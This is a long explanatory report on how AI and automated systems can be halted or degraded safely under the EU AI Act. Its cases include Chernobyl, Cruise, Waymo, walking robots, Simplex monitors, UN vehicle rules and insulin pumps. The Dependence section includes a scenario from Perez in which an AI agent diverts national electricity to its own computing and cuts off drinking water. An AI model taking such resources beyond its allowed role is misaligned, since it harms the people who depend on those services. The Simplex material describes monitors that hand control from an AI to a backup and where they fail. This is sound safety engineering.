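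In a nuclear reactor, the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in it is still decaying. This decay heat is about 6 to 7 per cent of full power immediately after shutdown, roughly 1.5 per cent after an hour and 0.4 per cent after a day. In a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, that is still about 12 megawatts after a day. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and decay heat melted the fuel in three of them.

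At Chernobyl, shutting down the reactor could briefly increase its power. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, describes how. Most of the neutron-absorbing rods had graphite attached below them. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below. Pressing the shutdown button started lowering the rods, which took 18 seconds to insert fully. As they moved down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of their channels. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the chain reaction in the lower core sped up before the absorbing part of the rods reached it.

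Engineers at another plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had discovered the effect in 1983. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised design changes, but made none. Apparently many people believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur, but they occurred on 26 April 1986.

The IAEA advisers think the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor" in the explosion. They do not call it the cause, because the reactor had other weaknesses, and a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have started much the same accident. They also retreat from their 1986 claim that the reactor would have been saved if the operators had not blocked an automatic shutdown. A provider that tests its stop only from normal operation could miss an effect like this, and people are most likely to press a stop during abnormal operation.

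### Place

Stopping a burning train in a tunnel is usually more dangerous than continuing to the next station, because passengers would have to walk out through smoke. Perez explains that on current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if someone uses it at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, and the European standard EN 16334-1 lets the driver keep going or stop somewhere safe. Under Regulation (EU) No 1302/2014, the EU's binding specification for passenger trains, the train brakes by default about ten seconds after the alarm unless the driver acknowledges it. The driver can also override that braking at any time.

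When an intervention replaces a stop, the person who asked for the stop may not know that, so they need to see that somebody has responded. In 2013 a motor fault at Holland Park station in London filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Ten years later, at Clapham Common, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers left a train in the same way.

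Aviation regulators make a similar allowance. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the order took effect immediately but allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their "soonest planned landing".

A driverless car has to choose where to stop. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the driverless car braked hard, hit her and came to a stop. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over out of traffic, dragging her forward.

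The additional harm in the crash came from the car moving again, though the crash is often cited as an example of a dangerous stop. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, noted in the recall summary that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Cruise estimated that the fault could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it changed the software so that the car would have stayed where it was. Pulling over is often the better choice after a minor bump, but the software had classified this collision incorrectly. When the software cannot classify a collision with confidence, staying still seems the better default.

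Staying still can also do harm. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

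Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car occasionally requests confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. So many cars did this at once that requests backed up and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It eventually suspended the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

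It is hard to say how bad the individual delays were. According to SFCTA, the company declined at a public hearing in March 2026 to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it has for each vehicle.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the taxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam may have required freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. He has argued for years that the minimal risk condition, the stopped state that automated cars are supposed to reach, needs a minimum standard. He says a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not should arguably lose its level 4 classification, which requires a car to cope without a human to fall back on.

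The concern extends beyond Waymo. In a 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had driven into emergency scenes.

### Balance

A two-legged robot stays upright by making constant small corrections, so it falls if someone cuts its power. If the robot is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 65 kilograms, and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 500 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from five metres. The robot can hit anyone within about 1.7 metres, including people it would not have touched if it had kept walking.

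Ordinary standards for industrial robots are written for machines that stay upright without power, so ISO opened a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, which can fall if they lose power. A controlled stop, in which the robot crouches before the power goes off, avoids most falls. But the robot can crouch only if its motors and balance controller work, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop.

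AI makes it harder to stop a walking robot safely. If the AI only decides where the robot walks, an overseer can halt the AI and leave a conventional balance controller running. If a trained neural network also does the balancing, the robot will fall once all of the AI has halted. The provider then has to either keep part of the AI running until the robot is on the ground or let the robot fall in an area that people cannot enter.

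### Dependence

Stopping an AI system can endanger the people who rely on it, even if the stopped machine itself is harmless. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent in charge of a country's energy allocation diverts electricity to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Halting the agent does not immediately restore the water supply, because the plants need days to recover. Here the agent causes the shortage, but a careless stop that shut down the plants along with the agent would have the same effect. A loss on this scale has happened without AI, when a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026.

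A stop can also cut off users whose access nobody objected to. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers to whom it had given the less restricted one. Access returned in stages until 1 July. Perez does not report any harm to those users, and an outage of under three weeks may have caused little. The harm would be greater for a hospital or a water company with no other way to do the same work.

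### When is stopping the better choice?

An overseer should stop a system when the harm the stop is likely to prevent exceeds the harm it is likely to cause. In symbols, stop if:

**p × e × H > S**

- p is the probability that the danger is real, given the alarm.
- H is the expected harm if the danger is real and the system continues.
- e is the share of that harm that a stop would prevent.
- S is the harm that the stop itself causes.

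False stops belong in this calculation because every stop incurs S, whether or not the danger is real. In 2018 one British train operator, Greater Anglia, counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Unnecessary braking can also injure people. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 cars that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up fast behind them. The investigation that led to the recall began with three reports of rear-end collisions. Cruise told the regulator that its cars did this much less often than human drivers, which may be true, but the braking can still cause collisions.

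In an invented example, a driverless vehicle on a fast road may have a serious sensor fault. Continuing with the fault causes 100 units of harm on average. Stopping in the lane prevents 80 per cent of that harm but causes 4 units of its own, with or without a fault, because other traffic may run into the vehicle. The vehicle should stop if the probability of a fault, p, is above 4 / (0.8 × 100), or 5 per cent.

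The value of p depends mainly on the alarm. Suppose the fault occurs on 10 of every 10,000 trips and the alarm detects 9 of those 10. If the vehicle never stopped, the total harm would be 1,000 units. The table shows what happens if it stops at every alarm.

| False alarm rate | False stops | Chance that an alarm is real (p) | Total harm | Better to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1.8% | 2,316 | No |
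| 1% | 100 | 8.3% | 716 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% | 356 | Yes |

In the middle row, the undetected fault causes 100 units of harm. The nine detected faults cause 20 units each, plus 4 for each stop, for a total of 216. The 100 false stops add 400. The break-even point is about 171 false stops, a false alarm rate of roughly 1.7 per cent. Obeying an alarm that sounds on 5 per cent of healthy trips would more than double the harm, because healthy trips are so much more common than faulty ones.

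The provider can improve the result without changing the alarm. If the vehicle can reach a lay-by before it stops, S might fall from 4 units to 1. The threshold then drops to 1.25 per cent, and obeying even the worst alarm in the table reduces the total harm to 789. The provider could also fit two of these poor alarms and stop the vehicle only when both go off. If their errors are independent, they cause about 25 false stops and detect 8.1 of the ten faults, for a total harm of 484. That is a strong assumption, because glare or dirt may affect both sensors at once.

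S also depends on how many systems stop together. One taxi waiting at a dark junction is a nuisance, but 1,500 taxis doing the same can hold up an ambulance. If a provider works out S for one vehicle and applies it to a fleet, the vehicles will stop too readily in situations that affect all of them at once.

The designer, rather than the person at the button, has to do this arithmetic in advance, and will rarely have figures this neat. The bigger problem is that H and S may fall on different people. Stopping may protect the passenger but harm someone waiting for an ambulance, and that choice can't be seen in a single total. Putting a violation of fundamental rights on the same scale as a dented bumper is even harder.

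If S is greater than e × H, stopping is unjustified even when the alarm is always right. Shutting off an airliner's flight controls in flight meets this condition for almost any fault.

### What does the law allow when no halt is safe?

Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, but it will apply to the AI safety components listed in Annex III for the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 describes these components as not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An overseer should therefore be able to halt one without cutting off the water, though the supply would then lack the component's protection.

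If a provider nevertheless concludes that its high-risk system has no safe halt, it arguably cannot legally sell the system. A stop that injures someone does not end in a safe state, and the final Act lacks the exception that Parliament proposed for stops that add risk. Article 9 supports this reading, since it requires providers to reduce a high-risk system's risks to an acceptable level. A product that is dangerous to run when it malfunctions and also dangerous to switch off would probably not meet that requirement.

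The opposing argument relies on the words "as appropriate and proportionate", since a stop button that makes an accident worse defeats the purpose of oversight. The stop rule also mentions intervening before interrupting. On this reading, a provider could leave out the stop and instead let the overseer slow the system down, restrict it or take over.

This second argument has more support in the text, but it helps fewer providers than one might expect. Only the AI has to halt, so an aircraft that can fly on under another controller has a safe halt. A train that continues to the next platform before stopping also has one, because the rule sets no time limit. If a halt is unsafe only in some phases of operation, proportionality can excuse the provider from offering one during those phases, but the overseer should still be able to move the system into a phase where it can halt safely.

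Some systems have no substitute controller and cannot reach a safe phase in time, such as a walking robot whose only balance controller is the AI. For these, the provider can reasonably offer intervention instead of interruption, provided that the intervention works. The provider would have to show in its technical documentation why each possible halt fails, what the overseer can do instead, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the overseer can neither stop the robot safely nor make it safe in another way, the provider should not sell it, because proportionality does not remove the requirements for effective oversight in Article 14 and acceptable risk in Article 9.

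## How can a system reduce its functions instead of stopping outright?

A system that cannot safely stop at once can often respond to a fault or an intervention by shutting off some functions and keeping the essential ones running. This is called graceful degradation. The system's designers decide beforehand which functions to shut off first, what triggers each reduction, and what conditions must be met before the system may restore functions.

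### A ladder of modes

Suppose an AI system keeps the pressure in a town's water mains within safe limits by adjusting pumps and valves. It would probably be a safety component under Annex III, so the stop rule would apply to it directly. Its designers might plan these modes (all details are invented):

| Mode | What runs the pumps | Step down when | Step back up when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The AI | Two sensors disagree for a minute | Already at the top |
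| Restricted | The AI, within 5% of a timetable written by engineers | Pressure leaves its normal range | Sensors have agreed for an hour |
| Timetable | The timetable alone | The timetable cannot hold the pressure | Pressure has been normal for a day and an engineer has found the cause |
| Manual | Operators | A main bursts | The shift manager approves |
| Halt | Nothing, and a water tower supplies the town for six hours | Already at the bottom | An engineer has inspected the pumps and pipes |

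The overseer can order any step down to a lower mode without waiting for its trigger. Lower modes use less automation, but they are not always safer. Halting is acceptable only until the tower is empty, so for most faults in the AI it is better to keep running on the timetable.

The conditions for stepping up are stricter than those for stepping down because a loose sensor may work for ten seconds, fail, and work again. If the system returned to full mode each time the sensor worked, the pumps would keep changing speed, and the pressure surges could crack a pipe. A faulty AI may also appear to work properly in a lower mode because it has less to do there, so the engineer has to find the cause of the fault before reconnecting it.

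Software that makes decisions about people can also reduce its functions in steps. A recruitment tool could go from rejecting applicants automatically to ranking them for a recruiter, and then to listing them in order of arrival. Recruitment can continue in each mode. But if the ranking is biased, the recruiter still sees a biased ranking in the middle mode, so a restricted mode helps only if it removes the faulty function.

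### How a simple controller takes over from the AI

The best-known architecture for automatically reducing a system's functions is Simplex, which dates from the 1990s. It is a form of runtime assurance, which checks a system's behaviour during operation instead of relying only on proof beforehand. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that runtime assurance matters more as controllers come to rely on unverified machine learning.

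Simplex has three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be an AI that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the machine. A simpler backup controller only has to keep the machine safe, and in the classic design engineers verify it in advance. A monitor, also verified, switches control between the two. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, in which the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

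The monitor repeats the same steps many times a minute or a second:

1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would take the machine by the next check.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from there, the monitor lets the action through.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

The third step depends on the recoverable region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets all safety constraints and operational limits. A state is recoverable if it is admissible and the backup can guarantee from there that every later state is also recoverable. A car heading towards a wall one metre away at motorway speed is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything yet, but no backup can prevent the crash.

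Suppose the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared, like the vehicle in the earlier section on safe states, which needed 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If a stationary obstacle lies ahead, any state at that speed with at least 40 metres to spare is recoverable. However, a monitor that waits until exactly 40 metres will often be too late, because the vehicle keeps moving between checks. With *d* for the distance, *v* for the speed, *a* for the acceleration the AI proposes, *b* for the backup's braking and *T* for the time between checks, the monitor should let the action through only if:

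**d − (vT + ½aT²) ≥ (v + aT)² / 2b**

The left side is the distance left at the next check, and the right side is what the backup would then need to stop. With a check every half second, the minimum distances are:

| The AI proposes to | Travel before next check | Stopping distance after that | Minimum distance now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.3 m | 44.1 m | 54.4 m |
| Hold its speed | 10.0 m | 40.0 m | 50.0 m |
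| Brake at 3 m/s² | 9.6 m | 34.2 m | 43.9 m |

Suppose the obstacle is 52 metres away. The monitor would reject a proposal to accelerate, because half a second later the vehicle would be doing 21 metres per second with about 42 metres left, and even full braking would end in a collision at nearly 5 metres per second. The monitor would allow the AI to hold its speed. At the next check the obstacle is 42 metres away, too close even for the AI's moderate braking, so the backup takes over and stops the vehicle with 2 metres to spare.

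A common shortcut is to ignore the proposed action and shrink the recoverable region by a fixed margin that covers the worst the AI could do before the next check. The monitor would then switch below 54.4 metres whatever the AI proposed, so it would take over more often than necessary. Checking ten times a second instead of twice would cut that distance to 42.8 metres and let the AI stay in control more often.

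All these figures assume a dry road. If rain reduces the backup's braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop, so a vehicle 52 metres from the obstacle cannot stop in time, even though the monitor still shows it as safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) states that safe switching is limited by how well the designers have described the recoverable region.

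Simplex also needs a definition of danger that a monitor can compute. Distance and speed provide one, but no comparable formula identifies the last moment when an unfair hiring process can still be corrected. A monitor for recruitment software can still enforce cruder limits, such as a maximum number of automatic rejections per day.

### What if the backup fails?

A backup runs rarely, so its defects can go unnoticed for years. Engineers disagree about how to deal with this. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes one school that requires strong evidence that the backup, the monitor and the switching logic work correctly, and another that assumes nothing about the backup.

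*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how the second approach can work. The system checks the backup's planned commands as it runs, so nobody has to verify the backup beforehand. If the checks do not finish in time, designs of this kind use a stored plan that has already passed. In one of the case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. The proof covers any backup the designer chooses, but the checks still need an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

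Neither approach helps if the monitor stops running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle, and an operating system crash can stop both along with the AI. It proposes restarting the whole platform and reloading its software quickly enough that the machine can still be recovered afterwards. A machine moving at 20 metres per second travels another 10 metres during a half-second restart. Putting the monitor and the backup on a separate computer avoids this shared failure but requires more hardware.

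Deployers can also find faults by deliberately using the backup. The waterworks could run on its timetable for one quiet day each month, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. The town would get slightly worse pressure control that day, which seems worth accepting to check that the timetable still matches the pipes.

### How an automated car hands over or stops

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself within its lane on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 kilometres per hour. The driver may do other things but has to take over when asked. The version that took effect in January 2023 sets out a detailed procedure for reducing the system's functions step by step.

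When the system detects that it cannot continue, it issues a transition demand, a visual warning combined with a sound or vibration. It keeps driving, possibly at a lower speed, and must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system starts what the regulation calls a "minimum risk" manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. It then turns on the hazard lights and stops the car, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately and brake harder.

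The distances are considerable. If the car holds its speed for the full 10 seconds and then brakes at the limit, the figures are:

| Speed | Distance while waiting | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue its takeover demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if nobody responds. At 130 kilometres per hour, that means more than half a kilometre ahead.

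The car has to stop where the risk is lowest, as far as circumstances allow. A system may drive faster than 60 kilometres per hour only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. Afterwards the system switches off, and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine, which makes this a latching stop like those on factory machines.

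A driver who is unsure which mode is active may let go of the wheel when nothing is steering. The regulation addresses this risk mainly through the displays it requires. A signal near the driver's line of sight shows that the system is active, changes when the system demands a handover, and is replaced by a warning when the system switches off. Films and games on the car's own screens stop as soon as the demand begins. When the system switches off, emergency braking stays on, but the system may not automatically switch to a lesser function that keeps the car moving or steering, apart from steering help that gradually fades out. The number of modes is deliberately small, which makes them easier to tell apart.

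The regulation does much less to address lost skill. The system checks that the driver is in the seat, belted and showing signs of being available, such as blinking or moving their head. It cannot check whether someone who has hardly driven by hand for a year can handle a skid.

A system can degrade as designed and still end in disaster, as the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 shows. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls dropped to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The aircraft was still flyable, but the crew pulled the nose up and never recognised the resulting stall, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had received no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. A provider that lists "manual" as a fallback mode is therefore assuming that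 operators can take over, and the deployer has to keep them able to do so through practice. AESIA recommends building a forced error mode into high-risk systems to test whether users trust them too much, and a deployer could use similar drills to rehearse a takeover.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets a fully automated vehicle respond to trouble with temporary restrictions, such as a lower top speed, or with a minimal risk manoeuvre. A person on board or at a remote station may order that manoeuvre but may not drive. Once the vehicle has stopped, the same person may ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 kilometres per hour, which could help if it is blocking an ambulance. Vehicles that can also be driven manually may switch modes only at a standstill. This prevents a sudden handover at speed but means that more failures end with a stopped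 car.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking. The car must go directly to its stopped state if it detects misuse or damage. It may continue if a positioning error briefly makes it appear to have left its permitted area. This tolerance is sensible at parking speeds, since a car that stopped at every such error would soon block the car park.

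The UN's vehicle forum adopted global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the draft regulation, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. Connected Automated Driving had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

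The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the vehicle's final state. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. It might stop in its lane, on the hard shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. The rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how. Designers therefore have more freedom than under Regulation 157, which sets a fixed waiting time and braking limit, but manufacturers have more to justify. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) opposed a lower standard for some vehicles, arguing that features with and without a human fallback must both aim to stop in a safe location.

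### How an insulin pump falls back to a fixed rate

Automated insulin delivery combines a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm that adjusts the flow of insulin every few minutes. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and their pumps normally hold only a rapid-acting kind that wears off within hours. If the pump stays off, their blood sugar rises and acids build up in their blood, a condition called ketoacidosis that can develop within hours and can be fatal.

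An insulin pump can keep its user alive without its control algorithm by delivering a basal rate, a steady background flow that the user and a clinician have set in advance. When the sensor fails or the user turns automatic control off, the pump returns to this rate and alerts the user, who then has to measure glucose and correct it by other means. Some systems first deliver a cautious temporary rate in case the sensor recovers.

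The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers medical devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically. Under the standard, the fallback mode is part of the controller's design, so the manufacturer has to specify what the device does when automatic control cannot continue. The standard applies to many kinds of treatment and does not set doses, so the manufacturer and the clinician have to decide what an insulin pump delivers in fallback mode, including its basal rate.

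The basal rate is not safe from every starting point either. In a simplified example that ignores food, a user's glucose is 8 millimoles per litre, each extra unit of insulin lowers it by 2.5, and anything below 4 is dangerous. The basal rate alone would hold glucose steady, so the user is safe only if no more than (8 − 4) / 2.5 = 1.6 extra units are still acting in the body when the sensor fails. If the algorithm has just given 3 extra units, glucose will fall far below 4 even though the pump is delivering only the basal rate.

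The fallback could begin with a pause. If the basal rate is 1 unit an hour, an hour without insulin offsets 1 of the extra units and raises the limit to 2.6, which is still short of 3. The designer therefore also has to cap how much insulin the algorithm may give during normal operation. The idea of a recoverable region applies here to insulin, as it did earlier to speed. "Stop the insulin" is a poor description of a safe state, because a pause that protects the user for an hour can put them in hospital if it lasts all night.

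### Is a fallback mode a "halt in a safe state"?

Article 15(4) is the Act's most direct provision on fallbacks. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and allows providers to achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans". Redundancy is optional, but a provider that doesn't use it would need a good alternative for a system that people depend on. Recital 75 describes fail-safe plans, which interrupt operation, but not backup plans, which in ordinary engineering language keep a function going by other means.

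These plans usually start automatically, whereas the stop rule in Article 14(4)(e) is about what an overseer can do. A provider can use one fallback for both purposes if the overseer has a command that triggers it. With Simplex, the provider would also have to change how control returns to the AI. The monitor normally hands control back to the high-performance controller when the system is "safe and stable" (*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, 2025). After an overseer has pressed stop, that automatic return would undo the decision within seconds, so the AI should stay disconnected until a person reconnects it.

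Whether the fallback counts as a halt depends on whether the AI system or the whole product has to stop. The better reading is that the AI system has to stop, so an insulin pump has halted in this sense when it falls back to its preset basal rate. Under Recital 12, the Act's definition of AI should not cover systems that merely carry out rules written by people, and a preset basal rate is such a rule. The engineering definitions of a safe state also support this reading. One could argue instead that the pump has not halted, because the provider sold the pump and its algorithm as one product and that product is still running.

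On that reading, the modes in this section would be classified as follows. The cars are included for comparison, since Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

| Mode | Is the AI still acting? | Status under the stop rule |
|---|---|---|
| Water pumps with the AI limited to 5% changes | Yes | Intervention |
| Water pumps on the timetable | No | Halt, if the timetable holds the pressure |
| Insulin pump on its basal rate | No | Halt, if little extra insulin is still at work |
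| Automated car at reduced speed | Yes | Intervention |
| Automated car during a minimal risk manoeuvre | Yes | On the way to a halt |
| Automated car at a standstill, system off | No | Halt, if the place is safe |

The neural-network backups that Mehmood and colleagues tested are harder to classify. They may be excellent protection under Article 15, but if an overseer presses stop and a second neural network takes over, AI is still flying the aircraft. A provider with such a backup would also need a final step, such as landing, after which no AI has to act.

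## Will the stop work when someone needs it?

A well-designed halt may still never happen, because a person has to start it. Escalators are about the easiest machines to stop, because anyone nearby can see the danger, reach the button and press it without asking permission.

### Do people press the button?

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. A marked stop button was beside him. According to Perez, who relies on press reports of the surveillance video, riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. Two of them briefly pulled at the man and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

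Two riders did try to help, so indifference does not fully explain this. Perez cites a study of public conflicts in which at least one bystander intervened in nine cases out of ten. People may be willing to act and still not think of the button. The transit authority later ran a campaign to remind riders of it. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but one case before it and one after are very little evidence.

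Training and a clear rule don't guarantee a stop either. Pilots know they are supposed to abandon a landing and climb away if the aircraft nears the runway too fast, too high or otherwise outside set limits, and they know how to do it. They do so in only about 3 per cent of these unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. Most unstable approaches presumably end in an ordinary landing, so crews learn that carrying on works.

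A recruiter who oversees ranking software could learn the same lesson. If the last ten odd-looking rankings were harmless, the recruiter will probably let the eleventh run. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. A provider could go further and have a serious alarm hold all outgoing rejections until the overseer releases them. An overseer who did nothing would then limit the harm instead of prolonging it, though a false alarm would delay replies to some applicants.

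An alarm also has to make sense to the person who hears it. In 2014, high-pressure alarms went off at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. Staff thought the cause was a familiar problem with water in the pipes. It was actually methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

People also become less vigilant when they watch a process that rarely needs them, such as a mostly reliable AI system. Perez reports that Ben Green, who studied forty-one policies on human oversight of government algorithms, concluded that such policies make algorithms seem legitimate on the basis of a check that people can't perform. This criticism is most serious for stops that depend on someone spotting bad outputs, and less serious for stopping a robot arm that is visibly out of control.

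### What stopped AI systems in recorded incidents?

Perez tried to count how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. His May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, held 1,480 incidents. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

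Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, about 80 per cent. Most of the 241 stops came from institutions. For example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it produced racist output, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Only 32 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system.

In 340 of the 972 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it, much as at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. For these, Perez recorded whether they lacked the technology to stop the system or the legal authority to use existing technology or compel someone else to use it. His example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. US courts kept using it after researchers had documented its racial skew, and no institution existed to suspend it.

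| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The pattern also reverses for systems that act over several steps with little supervision. The technology was missing in 30 cases and the authority in 5.

None of this measures how often stop buttons fail, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevented harm may never enter it. Perez also counts a stop only if it interrupts the harm, which excludes many later responses. For example, in 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall hit a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case counts as "no stop".

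Using language models as coders adds uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez settled the disagreements partly by rules fixed in advance and partly by his own judgement. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases in which the models had agreed and changed 5 of them, so both models can make the same mistake. The main result holds up fairly well despite these problems. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83 per cent had no stop.

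The split between authority and technology is much less secure. Under the coding rules, harm from deepfakes and similar content on platforms counts as a lack of authority. Perez tests this rule by reversing the 78 cases in which it settled a disagreement between the models. At worst, that lowers the overall share of cases missing authority from 80 to 68 per cent. But both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases where authority was missing. Recoding only those 249 as technical would reduce the share to 41 per cent.

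Deepfakes mostly come from systems that are not high-risk under the Act, so the physical harms matter more for the stop rule. In 51 of those 64 cases, the technology was missing, and Article 14 is meant to make providers supply it. The overlap with Article 14 is still limited, because 18 of the 51 cases involved chatbots, which are mostly not high-risk, and 15 involved vehicles, which Article 14 does not cover directly.

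### Who has to stop the system?

The Act divides the power to stop a high-risk AI system among four parties:

| Party | Trigger | What the party can or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer (Article 14) | None stated | Can intervene or interrupt the system |
| Deployer (Article 26) | Reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed | Must suspend its own use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority |
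| Provider (Article 20) | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | Must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers and others in the supply chain |
| Market surveillance authority (Articles 79 to 83) | Mainly a finding that the system presents a risk or breaches the Act | Can require correction, withdrawal or recall, and can act itself if the company does not |

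The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have competence, authority and support, so an employer arguably does not comply if a recruiter must find a manager before pressing the stop button.

A deployer must suspend use once it has "reason to consider" that there may be a risk, even without proof, and must inform the others "without undue delay". In EU product law, a product presents a risk if the harm it could do goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose, so the deployer has to judge what is acceptable. Suspension covers only the deployer's own use, so if one employer suspends its ranking software, other employers can keep running the same product.

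Article 20 requires the provider to correct or disable a system that does not meet the Act's requirements. It does not by itself oblige the provider to disable a system that meets every requirement but still harms people. In that case, a market surveillance authority can require measures under Article 82, which covers compliant systems that present a risk.

The authorities also have powers for particular situations. Under Article 80, they can examine a system that its provider has wrongly classified as not high-risk. Article 81 covers disputes over national measures. If the Commission finds a measure against a non-compliant system justified, every member state must restrict that system. Article 83 covers formal failings, such as missing technical documentation. These powers apply to a running system because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system's use.

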